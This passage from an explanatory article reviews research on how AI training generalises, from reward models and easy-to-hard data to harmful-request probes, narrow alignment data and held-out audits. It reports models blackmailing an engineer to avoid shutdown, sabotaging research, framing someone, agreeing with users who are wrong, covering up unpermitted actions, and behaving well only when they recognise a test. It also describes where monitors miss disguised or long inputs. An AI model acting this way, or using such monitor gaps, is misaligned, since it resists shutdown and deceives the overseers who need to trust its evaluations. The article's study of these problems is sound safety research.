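where S is the model's accuracy on the target after training on the source. T is the accuracy that the same model can reach when it trains on up to 650 labelled target examples, using the best of seven training methods. They treat T as an estimate of what the model is capable of.

For example, LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, scored 84% on questions about American history after being trained to judge answers to Python programming problems. Its elicitation was 87%, so T, its score after training on history questions, was about 97%. If another model also scored 84% but had a T of only 85%, its elicitation would be 99%. That model would need more knowledge of history to improve much, whereas LLaMA-30B already had most of the knowledge but didn't fully apply it.

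The measure has some weaknesses. The 650 target examples might teach the model something new or contain shortcuts of their own, which would make T too high. Clymer and colleagues removed the known shortcuts from some of the datasets for this reason. Elicitation also doesn't correct for guessing. A model that picked responses at random would score 50%, which gives an elicitation of 52% if T is 97%.

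Many of the shifts were large changes, such as from programming to history or from ordinary Python to a version with altered rules, and the reward models usually generalised well to these. They did much worse on shifts designed to reveal which rule they had learned. After training on ordinary instructions, for example, LLaMA-30B ranked responses that disobeyed an instruction above those that obeyed it if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. It also gave higher rankings to responses that repeated common misconceptions, and ranked accurate answers above inaccurate ones even when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

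T was close to 100% for most of the shifts, so the models could usually have learned to make the right choice. Clymer and colleagues found that perplexity under the original language model, which is lower for more predictable text, was a better predictor of failure. On target examples, the reward model chose the response with lower perplexity 70% of the time and the correct response only 66% of the time.

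The reward models weren't much more likely to repeat the base model's mistakes when predictability had been a better guide to the good response in training. This suggests that predictability wasn't an ordinary spurious correlation, even though good responses in the training data were often the more predictable ones. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that reward models more easily pick up features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable tone, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

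Larger models did better on the large shifts but not on the shifts designed to expose models that had learned the wrong rule. The pattern of successes and failures was similar across sizes, with a correlation of 0.95 between the 13-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models. A developer could therefore use a small model to look for likely failures in a somewhat larger one, although the study covered only a tenfold range of sizes.

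The researchers collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark and used it to compare training methods. They measured how far each method raised elicitation above the base model's, where the maximum possible gain was 48 points. Ordinary fine-tuning gained 4 points and mass mean shift gained 12. Mass mean shift computes the average difference between the model's internal activations on good and bad responses, then scores new responses by their position along that direction. When training and test data came from the same distribution, fine-tuning did better, with 94% accuracy compared with 86% for mass mean shift.

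This is another case where choosing a method by in-distribution accuracy leads to the wrong choice, but the comparison put fine-tuning at a disadvantage because the researchers chose the 15 shifts partly because fine-tuning did poorly on them. Mass mean shift did no better than guessing, or only slightly better, on six of the 15.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reached a more encouraging result. They gave language models examples of easy questions with correct answers, tested them on hard questions, and calculated

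supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. The first is the model's accuracy after learning from easy examples, the second after learning from hard examples, and the third without any examples. If the model scores 58% with easy examples, 60% with hard ones and 50% with none, easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap between having no examples and having hard ones.

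The questions came from four datasets covering school and college science, general knowledge and mathematical word problems. The researchers defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was given eight or ten examples in its prompt, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. On the school and college science questions, easy examples worked as well as hard ones.

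Easy data can be the better choice for training, because hard questions cost more to label and are mislabelled more often. On the college science questions, when the hard data had twice the error rate of the easy data, training on easy data worked better once 10% of its labels were wrong.

The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. For college science questions, examples from the eighth grade (age 13 to 14) recovered 74% of the gap and examples from the third grade (age 8 to 9) recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues think the easy examples prompt the model to use what it learned in pretraining, whatever the difficulty, rather than teaching it new skills. To check whether the model was just picking up the answer format, they gave it trivially simple questions in the same format. Performance still depended on how hard the examples were,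 so format wasn't the whole explanation.

The test questions were public, and some may have been in the pretraining data. A model that had memorised the answers to hard questions would gain little from examples of any kind. The measure also depends on how much hard examples help. If they raise accuracy from 60% to 63%, and easy ones raise it to 62.5%, the easy ones have recovered 83% of a gap of only three percentage points.

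### Why the two results differ

The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Clymer and colleagues also tested shifts from easy to hard tasks and often found good generalisation, although the shifts for general instructions and for programming were difficult enough to include in their benchmark. Hase and colleagues didn't test anything like the offer of $100.

That difference probably matters more than the difference in measures. A model that learns from correct answers to easy science questions could pick up the rule "give the true answer" or "give the answer that a textbook would give". Both rules fit the examples and also give the right answer to a hard college science question, so the model gets the same score whichever rule it has learned. Clymer and colleagues built some of their targets so that rules like these would give different answers.

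A model trained on human ratings could learn to give true answers or to give answers that convince the rater. On questions that the raters understand well, these two rules may favour the same answers every time, which makes the link between them a complete spurious correlation. When the raters can't check an answer, the rules may well favour different answers, because a convincing answer can be false. The study by Hase and colleagues is evidence that a model's ability carries over to harder questions. It is much weaker evidence that a model trained on human ratings would keep giving true answers when false ones would get the same rating.

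The measurement tampering datasets from 2023 pose a similar problem, with measurements that are reliable only in the trusted data. In all these studies, the researchers had the correct labels for the target, which they needed to score the models, so even their hard cases were ones that people could judge. The models are also several generations old. More recent work has looked at monitors for widely used models and at the character that developers try to give those models.

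### Monitors on long inputs and conversations

Companies use monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and other serious harm. A second language model can do this, but running it on every request takes a lot of compute. An activation probe needs much less, because it is a small classifier whose input is the internal activations that the first model already computes when processing the request.

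*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect harmful requests. Most of the training inputs were short, but some test inputs were close to a million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). An existing kind of probe, which gives more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, missed about 10% of harmful requests in short inputs and 88% in long ones. A simpler probe that averages over all tokens missed almost every harmful request in the long inputs.

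Averaging the token scores fails because the harmful part is such a small share of the input. If 200 harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score instead avoids this problem but makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, a harmless input of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. In the experiments, some probes that used the highest score caught every harmful request in the long inputs but flagged between 44% and 82% of the harmless ones.

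The team found two ways to fix most of this. The first was to add long inputs to the training data, which reduced the share of harmful requests missed in long inputs from 88% to about 1%, with false alarms on about 1% of harmless ones. But training then took 22 times as much compute. The second was a new design that averages scores within a short window, moves the window along the input and takes the highest average. It missed about 3% of the harmful requests in long inputs, with a similar rate of false alarms, even though it was trained only on shorter inputs.

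The probes with the best overall results still missed between 22% and 32% of the harmful conversations in the test, even though the training data included conversations with several turns. The training conversations were synthetic, and the team made some of them by joining single exchanges together, so they may have differed from the test conversations in important ways. Training on long inputs helped only a little with conversations, reducing the share missed from 36% to 29% for the probe that had improved so much on long inputs. None of the monitors reliably detected requests that someone had deliberately disguised.

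Language models used as monitors also had trouble with conversations, but less. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the harmful ones. Combining the two kinds of monitor gave the lowest overall error. In that setup, the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of inputs to Flash. This advantage is uncertain because the error bars were wide.

Kramár and colleagues also had to choose between probes without using the test data. They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the best validation score. This usually helped a little, but a different version often did much better on the test data. Changing the design mattered far more than choosing among versions of the same design. They found no monitor that was best on every kind of input, and they recommend using both a suitable design and varied training data.

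### Limited data on good behaviour

Developers train language models to be honest and avoid harm, but this training covers only a small part of the situations in which a model will be used. Further training for another purpose can change the model's behaviour in situations that neither set of training data covers.

In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways of preventing this with a limited amount of data on good behaviour, which they call alignment data. In one experiment, they trained a small model, Gemma 2, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The answer was always right, so the model always confirmed it. The training data therefore fitted two rules, "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user".

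The model got better at the mathematics but also became more likely to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected. It did this most in mathematics and less on capital cities and medical questions. The researchers then added examples in which the model rejected wrong claims about capital cities, but these did not prevent the problem on the original mathematical task. Only alignment data about greatest common divisors did. Narrow alignment data seemed to protect mainly the topics closest to it.

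In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop it from misbehaving on other subjects. They had about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these into the training data was not enough, because the model learned to behave well on the examples but not in general. Giving the examples much more weight prevented the misbehaviour but also reduced what the model learned from the rest of the data.

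Adding a penalty to the training loss worked best. The penalty grows as the model's predicted probabilities on the alignment examples move away from those of the original model. It may have protected more of the original behaviour than ordinary training on the same examples because ordinary training only makes the given answers more likely, while the penalty also discourages changes to the probabilities of all the other answers. The penalty didn't remove the trade-off between learning the task and staying well behaved, and the results for Gemma varied a lot between training runs.

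The researchers also built a simpler version of the problem. They taught Gemma to name a colour based on a point's position and a trigger word, then reversed the colours for words describing positive emotions. The answers for other categories of words should have stayed the same, but accuracy on them fell from 100% to zero. Adding examples with a single word from another category restored the answers for that word but did little for the rest. Using five words from the category also improved accuracy somewhat on categories that weren't in the added data.

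### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic had the same problem with its Claude models. In 2025, its researchers found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training meant to prevent this. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged across three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

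| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethics more fully | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of these dilemmas and fuller responses | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

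Training on dilemmas similar to these tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The tests alone would therefore have overstated how well the training worked. The advice conversations are much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to discuss it. Training on them reduced misbehaviour in the tests by as much as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with less than a twentieth of the data, and also produced the best overall result in the audits.

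Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour is better than only showing it good behaviour. The comparison supports this, but the two kinds of data also differed in other ways. Claude had rewritten the responses in the advice conversations to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time, so the quality of the responses could account for much of the advantage.

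Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. In one experiment, it reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents and stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The reinforcement learning tasks were related to harmlessness, so the result doesn't show that the benefit would survive long training on unrelated tasks.

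Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

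A December update from the same company was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement rather than a new experimental result, and it is compatible with the May results, which showed that some methods generalise better than others on a particular set of tests. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

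### How a held-out audit works

A held-out audit applies the idea of an out-of-distribution benchmark to behaviour, with the training situations as the source and the audit's situations as the target. In an automated audit, one language model typically sets up the situations and plays the people in them, while another looks for misbehaviour in the transcripts. The audit requires a reviewer that can recognise misbehaviour, but not a correct answer written in advance for each situation.

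If a model improves on situations like those in training but not on those in the audit, it has probably learned something narrow. This comparison distinguished the two training sets in the study by Kutasov and colleagues. They warn that training on cases like those in a test can stop the test from detecting misbehaviour that remains common elsewhere.

An audit has to stay separate from both the training data and the choice of training methods. If developers use its results to choose between methods, the audit becomes a validation set, and they need a second audit for the final check.

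A large number of transcripts can also be misleading, as with thousands of scans from a single hospital. If an audit runs each of ten scenarios 100 times, the sample size for judging the model's behaviour across situations is closer to ten than to 1,000. The scenarios also aren't a random sample of the situations the model will be used in.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 0% on their tests doesn't guarantee safety in other situations, and that their audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour by Claude Opus 4.5. In a 2026 report on AI agents that searched for ways to fix ten alignment failures, Anthropic described such audits as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

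### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in the audit as it would in a similar real situation. A model that can tell the two apart may behave well only when it seems to be in a test. Let q be the share of audit situations that the model recognises as tests, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those, and m₀ its rate in the others. The audit then measures

qm₁ + (1 − q)m₀

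Suppose a model recognises 80% of an audit's situations as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. The audit would find a misbehaviour rate of 2%, but the rate in real use, where nothing looks like a test, would be 10%.

Signs that an input is a test act like the background in Waterbirds, because they are present in most of the evaluation data but absent from most of the target data. If the model recognises every audit situation as a test, the audit provides no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

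In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, appeared 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations but had identified them as tests. The model had also been trained on dilemmas similar to some of the tests. Both facts could help explain its low misalignment scores, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

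One precaution is to test the model on situations it can't have read about. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Such a model can't recognise that scenario from pretraining, but it could still notice that a situation seems artificial. More realistic audits reduce this risk.

Evaluators can also change the model's internal activations so that it is less likely to treat a situation as a test, then see whether it behaves worse. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Nanda's team, discusses how Lindsey's team did this with Sonnet 4.5. If misbehaviour becomes more common, the rate measured originally was probably too low. The change might also disrupt the model in other ways, so it helps to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size.

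Auditors can also check whether a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering, but this check is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors using this check could not distinguish a model that recognised a test without writing about it from one that did not recognise the test.
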